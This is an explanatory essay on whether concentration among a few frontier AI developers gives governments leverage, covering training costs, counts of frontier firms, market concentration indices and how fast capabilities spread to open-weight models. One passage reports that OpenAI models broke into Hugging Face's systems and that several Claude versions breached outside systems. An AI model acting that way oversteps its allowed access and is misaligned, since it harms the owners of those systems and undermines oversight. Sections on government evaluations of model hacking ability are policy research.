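# Frontier Concentration as a Source of Leverage for AI Governance

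## Why a small number of frontier developers could make AI easier to govern

Most of the world's most capable AI models come from a small group of companies in the United States and China. Many researchers and some politicians have concluded that this may make AI easier to govern than a technology that anyone can build at home. If the dangerous part of an industry consists of five or ten firms, a government can write rules for those firms, inspect them, bargain with them and leave everybody else alone. Controls on chip exports, tests of models before release and proposals for AI treaties all draw on this reasoning to some degree. Its supporters hope to gain leverage, meaning the ability of governments, alone or in groups, to change what developers do without taking on burdens they can't bear.

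The reasoning combines several claims about engineering, money and politics, and any one of them could be false even if the others are true.

### What a frontier model is and why it costs so much

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. A frontier developer is a firm that trains such models. A single general-purpose model can write software, summarise a contract and explain a chemistry paper, whereas older systems each did one job.

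The boundary of the frontier moves with every release, and there is no settled definition. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) lists several. The one adopted at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul compares a model with the most advanced models of the day, while those found in statutes count the computation used in training. The list also includes the view that "frontier AI" is hype. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), an early white paper on the subject, defines a frontier model as one that could have capabilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety. The word "could" is deliberate, since many of the safeguards the paper proposes apply before anyone knows what the model can do.

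The statutory definitions rely on training compute, the total number of calculations used to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as multiplying two decimal numbers. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) puts OpenAI's GPT-2 at about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP and GPT-4, released in 2023, at about 2 × 10²⁵, ten thousand times as much. The European Union's AI Act requires safety evaluations of general-purpose models above 10²⁵ FLOP, and California's SB 53 applies to developers who train models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP (Rahman, 2026, *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*). Legislators like the measure because a developer can estimate compute before training starts, whereas capabilities often become clear only afterwards.

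All this computation is a fixed cost: the developer pays it before the first customer arrives, and pays the same whether the model ends up with a thousand users or a hundred million. The average cost of serving a customer is therefore

average cost = (fixed cost ÷ number of customers) + cost of serving one customer.

Suppose training a model costs $1 billion and serving each subscriber costs $20 a year. To break even in the first year, a firm with 100 million subscribers must charge each of them $30, while a firm with one million must charge $1,020. In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, Vipra and Korinek (2023) concluded that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, meaning that one firm can supply the market more cheaply than several can. They based this on the cost structure above and on the scarcity of data, chips and skilled staff.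 They expected intense competition among less capable models, which are cheaper to train.

*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman et al., 2024) estimates that GPT-4's final training run had a fixed cost of about $40 million, covering energy and the value the hardware lost during the run. Buying the hardware cost about $800 million, which is closer to what a newcomer would need. A newcomer could spend less by renting, but only if a cloud provider had a large enough cluster available. Across 41 models that ranked among the ten most compute-intensive at release, the cost of a training run grew 2.4 times a year from 2016. If that trend continued, the largest runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027.

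Chips have not improved fast enough to offset the growth in compute used for notable models. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) reports that this compute has doubled about every six months, while the computation a dollar buys has doubled only every two years or more. At those rates, developers use about sixteen times as much compute after two years, but each dollar buys at most twice as much, so they have to spend at least about eight times as much.

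### Five premises and a conclusion

The case for governing AI through its few leading developers comes apart into five premises.

| | Premise | What fails if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Few actors can train frontier models. | Supervision firm by firm. No regulator has the staff to examine hundreds of developers and follow each large training run. |
| 2 | The gravest new risks appear first in those models. | Testing at the frontier. Inspectors study the largest models while the danger comes from a small specialised one that no rule covers. |
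| 3 | Governments can identify these actors and reach them. | Reporting duties and domestic law. A developer trains out of sight, or in a country whose courts will not help. |
| 4 | The actors can bear the burden of compliance. | Licences and approval before training. Firms drop out, move away or get the law weakened. |
| 5 | They stay few for long enough. | Treaties and new agencies that take years to set up. They start work after the capability has spread. |

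If all five premises hold, a government can reduce the gravest risks from AI with rules that bind only a handful of firms, at a cost it can bear. If each premise has an 80 per cent chance of being true and they are independent, the chance that all five are true is about 33 per cent. But few policies depend equally on all five. For example, a duty to publish safety tests still works fairly well if the number of developers doubles, whereas a treaty that takes ten years to negotiate may not.

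The cost figures support the claim that few actors can train frontier models, and Belfield extends them to 2030. A training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need tens of millions of top-end chips, five gigawatts of power and, cumulatively, hundreds of billions of dollars, which in Belfield's view rules out every university, start-up and open-source group. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), however, cites the Chinese company DeepSeek as proof that small entities can build hugely influential and potentially risky models, and as a reason to avoid rules that look only at the size of the developer. DeepSeek does show that a small firm can build important models, but not that hundreds of firms could do the same.

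Sastry and colleagues explain that as developers add compute, a model's general error rate falls smoothly and predictably, but its ability at a particular task can jump (some researchers attribute part of the jump to all-or-nothing scoring). The gravest new risks should therefore appear first at the frontier, in the models that go furthest beyond earlier ones. In 2023 Anderljung and colleagues wrote that deployed models did not yet appear to have capabilities dangerous enough to meet their definition. By October 2026, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI*, OpenAI had admitted that a combination of its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four versions of Anthropic's Claude had also breached outside systems. Both companies are frontier developers, as expected, though this may be partly because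 large developers run more tests and face more scrutiny.

Rules on frontier models, however, offer little to a policymaker who worries mainly about specialised biological or chemical tools. Anderljung and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers asked a narrow drug-discovery system for maximally toxic molecules and got more than 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons. Anderljung and colleagues deliberately left such narrow systems out of their definition of frontier AI because they thought more targeted law should cover them.

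The third premise requires governments to find frontier developers and to reach them, and these tasks differ greatly in difficulty. Finding them is fairly easy at present because their data centres use so much power and land that, Rahman argues, satellite images and monitoring of the electricity grid can reveal the sites. New algorithms could let a developer spread one training run over many smaller sites, so Rahman wants governments to register clusters of chips above a set size. Reaching a developer depends on law and politics. The US government can send an inspector to a developer in San Francisco, but the British government has to ask for access.

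Belfield argues that compliance is a small burden because safety reports and tests cost a small fraction of what a frontier model costs to develop, and only a few companies do frontier training runs, once or twice a year. This is plausible for paperwork and testing, but delay is a different kind of burden, because a rival may take the market if a regulator holds back a release for three months. A firm that can afford to comply can also afford lawyers and lobbyists, so a government can infer little from the firm's wealth about its willingness to comply.

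How long the number of developers must stay small depends on the policy. Belfield thinks the international institutions in question may take years or decades to build, and that they would be undercut if the link between compute and capability broke down, if it became hard to concentrate enough electricity in one place, if algorithms improved greatly, or if distributed training became workable. New entrants also matter for agreements already in force. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) points out that an agreement among the leading laboratories does not bind any other developer.

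### Who made the argument

Sastry and colleagues name T. Hwang, writing in 2018, as one of the first to point out how much computing power matters for governing AI. The idea became a policy programme in 2023. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a history of British AI regulation, describes the reasoning at the time. The most capable models needed ever more computing power, so governments could regulate only a handful of the riskiest models and leave most AI companies unaffected. Anderljung helped make this argument, so the history is partly a participant's account. A 2023 white paper called for safety standards, registration and reporting by frontier developers, and possibly licences. Its contributors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Also in 2023, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft founded an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum,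 and EU lawmakers proposed a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, which only a handful of models then exceeded.

In February 2024, Sastry and colleagues argued for intervening through computing power, since chips are physical objects from a concentrated supply chain and governments can count them and withhold them. Belfield gave perhaps the fullest version of the argument that September, using nuclear regulation as the model. Belfield argues that international governance can focus on "5-10 of the biggest companies in the world", and adds that each category of sensitive nuclear equipment has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have between one and three.

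Critics have raised three main objections. First, a regulator that deals with the same few firms for years may come to serve them instead of the public, a danger that Vipra and Korinek link to concentration in this market. Second, licences and controls on computing power may entrench those firms and the states that host them, as Sastry and colleagues themselves acknowledge. Third, the cost of reaching a given level of capability may fall so far that controlling the largest training runs achieves little. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) implies this through an economic model in which each further increase in scale gives the leaders a smaller advantage.

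The argument appeared in the British Labour Party's June 2024 manifesto, which promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The party did not confirm which companies it meant, as the law firm Akin Gump noted in *UK Labour Party's Manifesto Introduces Regulation of AI* (2024). Labour won the election, and in its first King's Speech, the formal statement of a government's legislative plans, it said that it would seek to legislate for the developers of the most powerful models. On 18 November 2026, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee reported in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that the United Kingdom still had no legislative framework for frontier AI.

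There were still only a handful of companies to regulate, but Britain had little leverage over them. Ritchie and colleagues suggest that ministers feared losing investment, especially American investment, from companies that could easily go elsewhere. They quote Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, as saying that the firms he dealt with spent more on innovation than the entire British state, and that this called for humility and statecraft.

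### Fewness and dependence

Two different advantages hide in the phrase "only a handful of companies". Fewness lowers a government's costs, because it has fewer firms to find, monitor and bargain with. Dependence is what makes those firms comply: they need something that the government can withdraw, such as chips, access to a market, a licence or a public contract. In rough terms, a firm complies when

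cost of complying < chance of punishment × loss if punished.

The number of firms can affect the chance of punishment, since a regulator can watch three firms more closely than thirty, but dependence determines the size of the loss.

Fewer developers cost less to supervise, but a government's leverage over them depends on what they would lose by refusing its demands. In one hypothetical country, ten frontier developers train on imported chips under a permit that the trade ministry renews every year. In another, three developers train abroad on their own hardware and earn very little in the country. Supervising one firm costs either government $5 million a year, so the first spends $50 million and the second $15 million. Both governments demand safety tests that cost each firm $40 million a year. Losing the permit would cost a firm in the first country $2 billion a year. Even a 5 per cent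 chance of that is an expected loss of $100 million, so all ten firms run the tests. In the second country, expulsion would cost a firm $30 million a year, which is less than the tests cost, so all three firms refuse to run them even if expulsion is certain.

Under Belfield's proposal, a state would make developers depend on it by allowing only those that accept oversight to accumulate the chips that a frontier run needs. A state that neither makes the chips nor hosts the data centres cannot make that offer. Having few suppliers can even work against such a state, because a government that expels one of three loses a large part of what its own hospitals, banks and ministries use. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, made a related complaint in October 2026, warning that the country relies more and more on technology developed elsewhere, according to ITPro.

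Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, resumed testing that month, with Google's Gemini 4 Argon among the models. The Trump administration had earlier blocked access for testing bodies outside the United States. There were few developers throughout, but British access depended on the US government because the leading American firms work on its territory.

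British ministers have since looked for ways around this. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reported on a clause in a cyber security bill that would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. The clause would give the government legal authority, but a foreign company that refused an inspection would still risk only what it has at stake in Britain. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, also wants to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 for talks on AI, according to the Cyprus Mail's *Burnham to highlight ‘huge risks’ of frontier AI* (2026). Talks are probably the more promising route for a country in Britain's position, because the G20 states together control far more of the chips, data centres and customers that frontier developers need than Britain does alone.

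## Counting the developers and states at the frontier

A government that wants to supervise frontier developers one by one needs a list of them. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) puts the number of American frontier developers at five to ten. The range is wide because a firm can be at the frontier by one measure and well behind it by another.

### What each measure counts

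One way to count frontier developers is to measure how far each firm's best model trails the leader. The research group Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many benchmarks (standardised tests) into a single score. Epoch set the scale by assigning 130 to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to OpenAI's GPT-5, so only the differences between models' scores are informative. According to Epoch AI, the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so a five-point gap represents roughly four months of progress.

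This count treats OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159.4 in Epoch AI's data from May 2026, as the leader. At least three other firms had a model within five points of it: Google (156.6), Anthropic (156.2) and Meta (155.1). A ten-point limit adds at least three Chinese firms, Moonshot (151.6), Alibaba (150.2) and Z.ai (149.9). But the scores are estimates, and the uncertainty range for each of these Chinese models extends inside the five-point limit, so the data can't firmly distinguish a count of four firms from a count of seven.

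*The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported that by October 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 shared first place, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon was closer to the top than any Gemini model since February. The order also depends on the subject. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* put Astra first in mathematics but three points behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 in software. On one test in Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, Alibaba's Qwen4 Max, released in November 2026, scored 1,809 against 1,767 for Claude Fable 5.1. A government concerned mainly with one kind of risk may therefore need a different list of frontier developers from one concerned with general ability.

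Training compute seems more objective, but many developers keep it secret. Epoch AI's data to December 2025 put Grok 4, from xAI (now SpaceXAI), at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, above California's threshold of 10²⁶. OpenAI, Anthropic and Alibaba have models with estimates above the European threshold of 10²⁵. Google's recent models have no estimate, but Google surely belongs on the list, since Vipra and Korinek cite a cost of $630 million for its first Gemini model, compared with $100 million for GPT-4, which used more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

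Even with perfect disclosure, a count by training compute would include one firm and leave out another whose model is about as capable. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 used an estimated 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about one eighty-sixth of the figure for Grok 4, yet scored slightly higher on the capabilities index. Kimi came out six months later, and Epoch calls the Grok estimate speculative, but these two facts probably don't account for such a large gap.

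Which companies have the most AI compute depends on whether one counts owners or users. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) lists the largest users as OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI. Only Google and Meta are on both lists. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. A rule that applied only to owners of large clusters would cover Oracle but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

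Governments have done little to settle the count. Britain's Labour Party promised to regulate a "handful" of companies but did not confirm which ones. Vipra and Korinek record that in January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission, a competition regulator, opened an inquiry into Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The inquiry covered five firms, but the commission chose them for their business ties and did not include Meta.

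Ball and Ramakrishnan's range of five to nine developers is probably the best working figure for the United States. The lower end counts the five largest users of compute. The upper end adds Amazon and Microsoft, which also have laboratories that build large models; Nvidia, which offers its own models; and the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, which released one in November 2026. China's six leading AI firms and France's Mistral bring the world total to about sixteen. Mistral is the most doubtful of these, because its Medium 3 model scored about 135 on Epoch's index in May 2025, when OpenAI's o3 was already at 147.

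| Measure | Date | Firms | Home states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 5 points of the leader on Epoch's index | May 2026 | At least 4 | United States |
| Within 10 points | May 2026 | At least 7 | United States, China |
| Model estimated above 10²⁶ FLOP | December 2025 | At least 1 | United States |
| Model above 10²⁵ FLOP, counting Google | December 2025 | At least 5 | United States, China |
| Largest users of AI compute | December 2025 | 5 | United States (Chinese firms not yet covered) |
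| Largest owners of AI compute | December 2025 | 5 | United States |
| Named in the US competition inquiry | January 2024 | 5 | United States |
| Broad list of serious developers | November 2026 | About 16 | United States, China, France |

### One state, two or three

The number of states changes much less than the number of firms. Every model that has led Epoch's index since 2023 came from the United States. Over the same period, Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. So there is one frontier state if only the leader counts, and two if a lag of some months is acceptable.

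Counting a third state at the frontier requires a generous definition. France qualifies if Mistral counts as a frontier developer. Britain's claim rests on Google DeepMind, which began as a British laboratory and was bought by Google in 2014. Epoch listed DeepMind under both the United States and the United Kingdom in its data to December 2025, but under the United States alone in its data for May 2026. Nothing in the laboratory's work explains the change, and under either listing the British government would be dealing with a subsidiary of an American company.

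These counts are based on where companies are headquartered. American cloud companies often build data centres abroad, and Chinese developers can rent computing power outside China, so more states host frontier hardware than host frontier developers. As of early 2026, Epoch had not broken compute down by location, and its figures for China exclude smuggled chips.

### Why there are so few, and why the names change

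Vipra and Korinek attribute the small number of firms mainly to the high fixed cost of training, which creates economies of scale: the firm with the most customers has the lowest average cost. Most of the cost falls in pre-training, the stage in which a model acquires its general abilities. About three quarters of the $630 million spent on Gemini went to computing, and most of the rest went to staff. Adapting a finished model to a particular job costs far less, and answering a single question costs even less.

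Economies of scope arise when it costs less to make several products together than separately. The same AI model can edit a letter, check code and plan a holiday. A firm that sells to ten industries therefore pays for only one pre-training run, instead of the ten that would be needed if ten specialists each built their own model.

Vertical integration, the control of several stages of production by one firm, adds to the advantage. Google designs chips, trains models on them and builds the models into its office software, so it avoids paying a supplier's profit margin at each stage. It also has data from its own platforms. An integrated firm can deny rivals the inputs or customers they need.

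Frontier developers can still compete fiercely on price, even though very few firms can afford to enter the market. Vipra and Korinek observed that in early 2024, OpenAI and Google charged prices that barely covered the cost of running their models. They compared this to Bertrand competition, in which rivals undercut each other until the price falls to the cost of serving one more customer. At that price a firm earns nothing towards the cost of pre-training, so it can continue only while investors or a parent company pay for it.

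The ranking of frontier developers has changed since February 2024. At that time, OpenAI and Google each scored about 90 on MMLU, a test of knowledge and problem solving, and nobody else was within eight points. Anthropic was sixth, behind Mistral, the American start-up Inflection and the Chinese company 01.AI. Anthropic has since caught up with OpenAI on Epoch's index. Its Claude Fable 5.2 overtook Google's Gemini 4 Carbon in November 2026 on a separate index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. The blogger thezvi noted in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that this lead disappeared when Fable 5.2 ran one step below its maximum setting, leaving the top models tied at 62.

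Vipra and Korinek were unsure whether new models from Meta and xAI could compete at the frontier. Both firms ended 2025 among the five largest users of compute, and Meta was within five points of the leader by May 2026. Mistral, Inflection and 01.AI were not among the seven firms identified within ten points of the leader. A law naming the leading developers of February 2024 would have covered Inflection but not xAI.

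First-mover advantages have therefore been weaker than one might expect from the cost structure, a possibility that Vipra and Korinek left open. Costs have risen much as they expected. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. The firms that caught up had rich backers, as Anthropic did in Amazon and Google, or a rich parent company. Two firms were clearly ahead in early 2024 and three were close to the top in October 2026, so the number of leading firms has changed much less than which firms they are. So far the market has behaved like a small oligopoly whose members keep overtaking each other, which fits Vipra and Korinek's expectation that the need for computing power would restrict frontier models to a few well-funded laboratories.

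### Measuring concentration

A simple count treats a giant and a straggler as equals. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index corrects for this by squaring each firm's percentage share of a market and adding the results:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ².

A monopoly has an index (H) of 100² = 10,000. Five equal firms have an index of 5 × 20² = 2,000, and ten equal firms have an index of 10 × 10² = 1,000. Dividing 10,000 by H gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same index.

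Epoch's median estimates for December 2025, in units equal to one Nvidia H100 chip, are 1.74 million for OpenAI (28 per cent), 1.58 million for Google DeepMind (26 per cent), 1.19 million for Anthropic (19 per cent), 1.00 million for Meta (16 per cent) and 0.62 million for SpaceXAI (10 per cent), with approximate shares of the five-firm total in brackets. These shares give an H of about 2,200, equivalent to four and a half equal firms. The estimate for DeepMind is very uncertain, but even its upper limit of 2.5 million would raise H only to about 2,450.

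The choice of market matters far more. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* uses a reference figure of 16 million H100-equivalents in operation worldwide. The five laboratories account for 38 per cent of that total and contribute only about 330 points to the index. The remaining users would add little if they are numerous and small. The laboratories are the same size as before, but the market now includes the recommendation systems that choose posts and advertisements, along with every other company that runs AI.

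The frontier looks more concentrated when measured by revenue. Epoch found in October 2026 that China's six leading AI firms earn about 10 per cent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. If those eight firms were the whole market, OpenAI and Anthropic would hold 91 per cent of it. The lowest possible H, with revenue split equally within each group, would be about 4,150, equivalent to 2.4 equal firms. H for the wider market is probably lower, because this calculation omits Google and Meta, which don't disclose how much of their advertising income depends on AI.

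For capability, distance from the leader is a more sensible measure than H, because capability doesn't divide into shares. Applying the formula for H to the seven firms' scores from May 2026 gives about 1,430, the same as for seven equal firms. But the zero point of Epoch's scale is arbitrary, and subtracting 149 from every score raises H to about 2,030 even though no model has become better or worse.

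Compute, revenue and capability give different pictures of concentration because a chip or subscription that goes to one firm does not go to another, whereas several firms can achieve the same capability. Compute and revenue matter most to a government looking for leverage, since it may be able to take away a firm's chips and customers. It can use capability to identify the firms it needs to reach.

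### Firms that own parts of each other, and firms that nobody sees

All these figures treat firms as separate, but many are linked by investment. Vipra and Korinek found that by early 2024 Microsoft had invested in OpenAI, Inflection and Mistral. Alphabet and Amazon had invested in Anthropic, and the chipmaker Nvidia had invested in Inflection and the Canadian developer Cohere. These stakes may have changed since, but such links can make a large difference to a count. In 2023 ChatGPT had 39 per cent of spending on generative AI, Microsoft's products had 30 per cent and Google had 7 per cent. Counted separately, the three contribute about 2,470 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. Counting Microsoft and OpenAI as one supplier, because Microsoft's products ran on OpenAI's models, raises the figure to about 4,810.

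Google's relationship with Anthropic is just as hard to classify, since Google has been its investor, its supplier of computing power and its competitor. SpaceX, the parent of SpaceXAI, rents computing capacity to both of them. Outside investors also own part of some data centres that Epoch attributes to a single technology company. A regulator could find such links useful, because pressure on one cloud provider may affect several developers. The links also mean that five companies listed separately may not make their decisions independently.

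Public data include little information about models that developers keep to themselves. Epoch's table lists an "AI co-mathematician" from Google DeepMind as unreleased and has no score for it. PYMNTS reported that OpenAI restricted its GPT-6 Cyber model to approved security customers. If a developer's best model is internal, any ranking based on released models understates its position, and outsiders cannot know by how much.

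A start-up with several billion dollars and no product is even harder to count. It has no benchmark scores or revenue, and if it rents its chips, it doesn't appear among the owners of compute either. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest regulating firms by their annual spending on AI research or computing. A government that collected those figures could find such a start-up before it released anything.

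## How long control over a given capability lasts

Only a few firms have been at the frontier since at least early 2024, though not always the same ones. A policymaker also needs to know how long those firms will be the only ones with a particular capability, such as breaking into a company's network. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) presents a simple model of how capabilities spread from rich developers to poorer ones.

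### From dollars to performance

A developer invests i dollars in training compute. Hardware turns the money into a number of calculations, b, and algorithms turn the calculations into a model with performance p:

b = f_h(i)

p = f_a(b) = f_a(f_h(i)).

f_h is hardware price-performance, or how much calculation a dollar buys, and f_a is algorithmic efficiency. Pilz and colleagues write the combination as f_c, so p = f_c(i). They use "performance" to mean something a developer can measure directly, such as how well a language model predicts the next word. A capability is a practical task the model can do, such as writing a working program.

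Chips get cheaper and algorithms get better, so the same investment buys more each year:

f_c(i) next year > f_c(i) this year, for every i.

A developer that keeps its budget fixed will therefore train better models, which Pilz and colleagues call the performance effect. The access effect is that matching last year's performance takes a smaller budget than it did last year, so more actors can afford it.

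A made-up scoring rule makes the consequences easier to follow. Let

score = 10 × log₁₀(dollars invested × efficiency),

with efficiency starting at 1. A leader that invests $1 billion scores 90, and a small firm that invests $10 million scores 70. Suppose models can break into corporate networks from a score of 90 upwards. Once efficiency has risen tenfold, the leader scores 100 and the small firm 80. After another tenfold rise they score 110 and 90, so the small firm now has the ability that only the leader had at the start. But the leader is still 20 points ahead, and it was first to everything between 90 and 110. Pilz and colleagues reach the same result in general terms: large investors discover new capabilities first, including dangerous ones, while older capabilities spread.

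### Where the model breaks

Pilz and colleagues start by assuming that each actor's investment stays constant, that everyone benefits equally from better chips and algorithms, and that actors can use only the models they train themselves. They then relax all three assumptions because none is realistic.

Leading developers have raised their investment quickly. Pilz and colleagues use an estimate that it doubles every two years, slower than the growth in training costs that Cottier and colleagues later found. If the leader in the example quadruples its spending while efficiency rises a hundredfold, it ends on 116 instead of 110. The small firm still reaches 90 at the same time as before, so the extra spending widens the lead but doesn't prolong control over the older capability.

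Secrecy prolongs control over a capability, because a small firm that has to rediscover an algorithm or wait for it to leak gets the resulting cost reduction later. OpenAI published the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but disclosed almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. Google, Meta and Amazon also design some of their own chips.

A ceiling on performance lets smaller firms catch up with larger ones. Programs have recognised handwritten digits with more than 99 per cent accuracy since the early 2000s, so a richer developer has little left to gain on that task. If scores in the example could not exceed 100, the small firm would catch up with the leader once efficiency had risen a thousandfold. Ceilings also affect security, because once a model can do a harmful task well enough, a better model helps only if defenders can use it.

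The assumption that actors can use only the models they train is least true of open-weight models. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the model's parameters, the numbers learned in training, so anyone with enough hardware can run and modify it. Users need no training budget, and the developer can't take the model back. Someone who steals a model's parameters can use it just as freely. A developer that sells access through its own servers keeps more control, because it can refuse requests and close accounts.

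Some capabilities never took much compute to develop. Pilz and colleagues point out that AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, took about 10²⁰ FLOP to train, a thousandth of what OpenAI's GPT-3 took. When a tool takes so little compute to train, there is hardly any period in which only rich developers can build it.

### A decay formula

Suppose a capability costs C to train today and the cost falls by a factor r every year. After t years it costs C ÷ rᵗ. An actor with a fixed budget B can afford it when C ÷ rᵗ = B, and taking logarithms gives

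t = ln(C/B) ÷ ln(r).

For a capability that costs $1 billion today, the waits are as follows.

| Yearly fall in cost (r) | Wait with $10 million | Wait with $100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 4.2 years | 2.1 years |
| 6 times | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 16 times | 1.7 years | 0.8 years |
| 60 times | 1.1 years | 0.6 years |

The wait grows only with the logarithm of the cost, so high prices give limited protection. At r = 3, a capability that costs $10 billion instead of $1 billion stays out of reach for 2.1 years longer. If the actor's budget also grows by a factor g each year, the denominator becomes ln(r) + ln(g). With r = 3 and a budget that doubles every two years, the wait for an actor with $10 million falls from 4.2 years to 3.2.

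The formula covers only the cost of computation in a training run. A newcomer also has to pay for staff, data and failed experiments, so its wait may be longer than the formula's estimate. The wait may be much shorter if someone else trains the model and gives it away.

### How fast the cost of training falls

Most of the measurements that Pilz and colleagues cite come from image recognition. Hobbhahn and colleagues found that the amount of computation a dollar buys doubles about every two years as chips improve, a factor of 1.4 a year. Erdil and Besiroglu found that the computation image classifiers needed for a given accuracy halved every nine months between 2012 and 2022, a factor of 2.5 a year. Multiplying the two factors gives an r of about 3.6. Hernandez and Brown had earlier found that the computation needed fell by 97.7 per cent between 2012 and 2019, which is a factor of 1.7 a year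 from algorithms alone, or 2.4 with cheaper chips.

Prices show a similar trend. Training a classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, so the cost fell by a factor of about 3.8 a year. For language models, Pilz and colleagues compare GPT-3, which cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, with a model that the company Mosaic claimed two years later matched it for a tenth of the price. That implies an r of about 3.2, but the estimate relies on two data points and a company's account of its own work.

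These figures put r between 2.4 and 3.8. The table includes rates of 6, 16 and 60, all well above anything in this evidence, to show how much would change if costs fell far faster for language models than they did for image classifiers. Pilz and colleagues acknowledge that there is little analysis outside image recognition.

Researchers also disagree about whether progress in language models follows a steady curve. The forum post *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* rejects the exponential estimates of Epoch AI and of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. It separates lasting algorithmic gains from tuning for particular hardware, which eventually hits a limit, and from improvements in data. Those data improvements include distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

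A reply titled *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims* argues that efficiency gains have been large but concedes that distillation and data labelling account for some of the biggest. In one of its examples, DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, matched two models from 2023, Cerebras-GPT and Pythia, on a test of common sense with about a tenth of the computation. Nothing in the published method obviously explains the difference, so some of the best developers' know-how evidently had not reached everyone else by 2023.

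Part of this dispute is about what to count. Someone studying algorithms has good reason to leave out distillation, but a regulator who wants to know when a poorer actor will have a capability should include distillation and every other shortcut that actor can take.

### The measured lag of open-weight models

We can check directly how long control lasts by comparing open-weight models with the closed frontier. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which it would have matched the closed frontier. The average lag was four months. This test favored open-weight models, because Epoch treated them as level unless the older closed model was significantly better. When Epoch required the open-weight model to score strictly higher, the lag rose to six months.

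The average gap on Epoch AI's capabilities index was 8 points, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 7 to 11. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, the frontier takes about seven months to advance that far, so the stricter figure is probably more accurate. Epoch says its method may understate the gap because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests and closed developers don't always release their best models. Its previous estimate, from October 2025, was three months and about 7 points.

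Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured hacking ability separately. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. It focuses mainly on GLM-5.2, which the Chinese developer Z.ai released in June 2026. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, considers GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model of its time.

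On 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from February. In AISI's simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5 from the previous November. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind. It also warns that the narrower gap is not a basis for predicting when open-weight models will match Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models that made unusually large jumps in April 2026.

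Other estimates of the lag are slightly longer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the cyber lag at six to seven months as of October 2026, with GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model. CAISI placed the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier in overall capability, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. These estimates rest on different models and tests, so the range of four to eight months is weak evidence of whether the lag is growing or shrinking.

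### Why the lag is shorter than the formula predicts

Falling training costs can't explain a lag of a few months. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax combined. With C/B = 10 and r = 3.6, the formula gives a wait of 1.8 years. Costs would have to fall a hundredfold every year to shorten the wait to six months.

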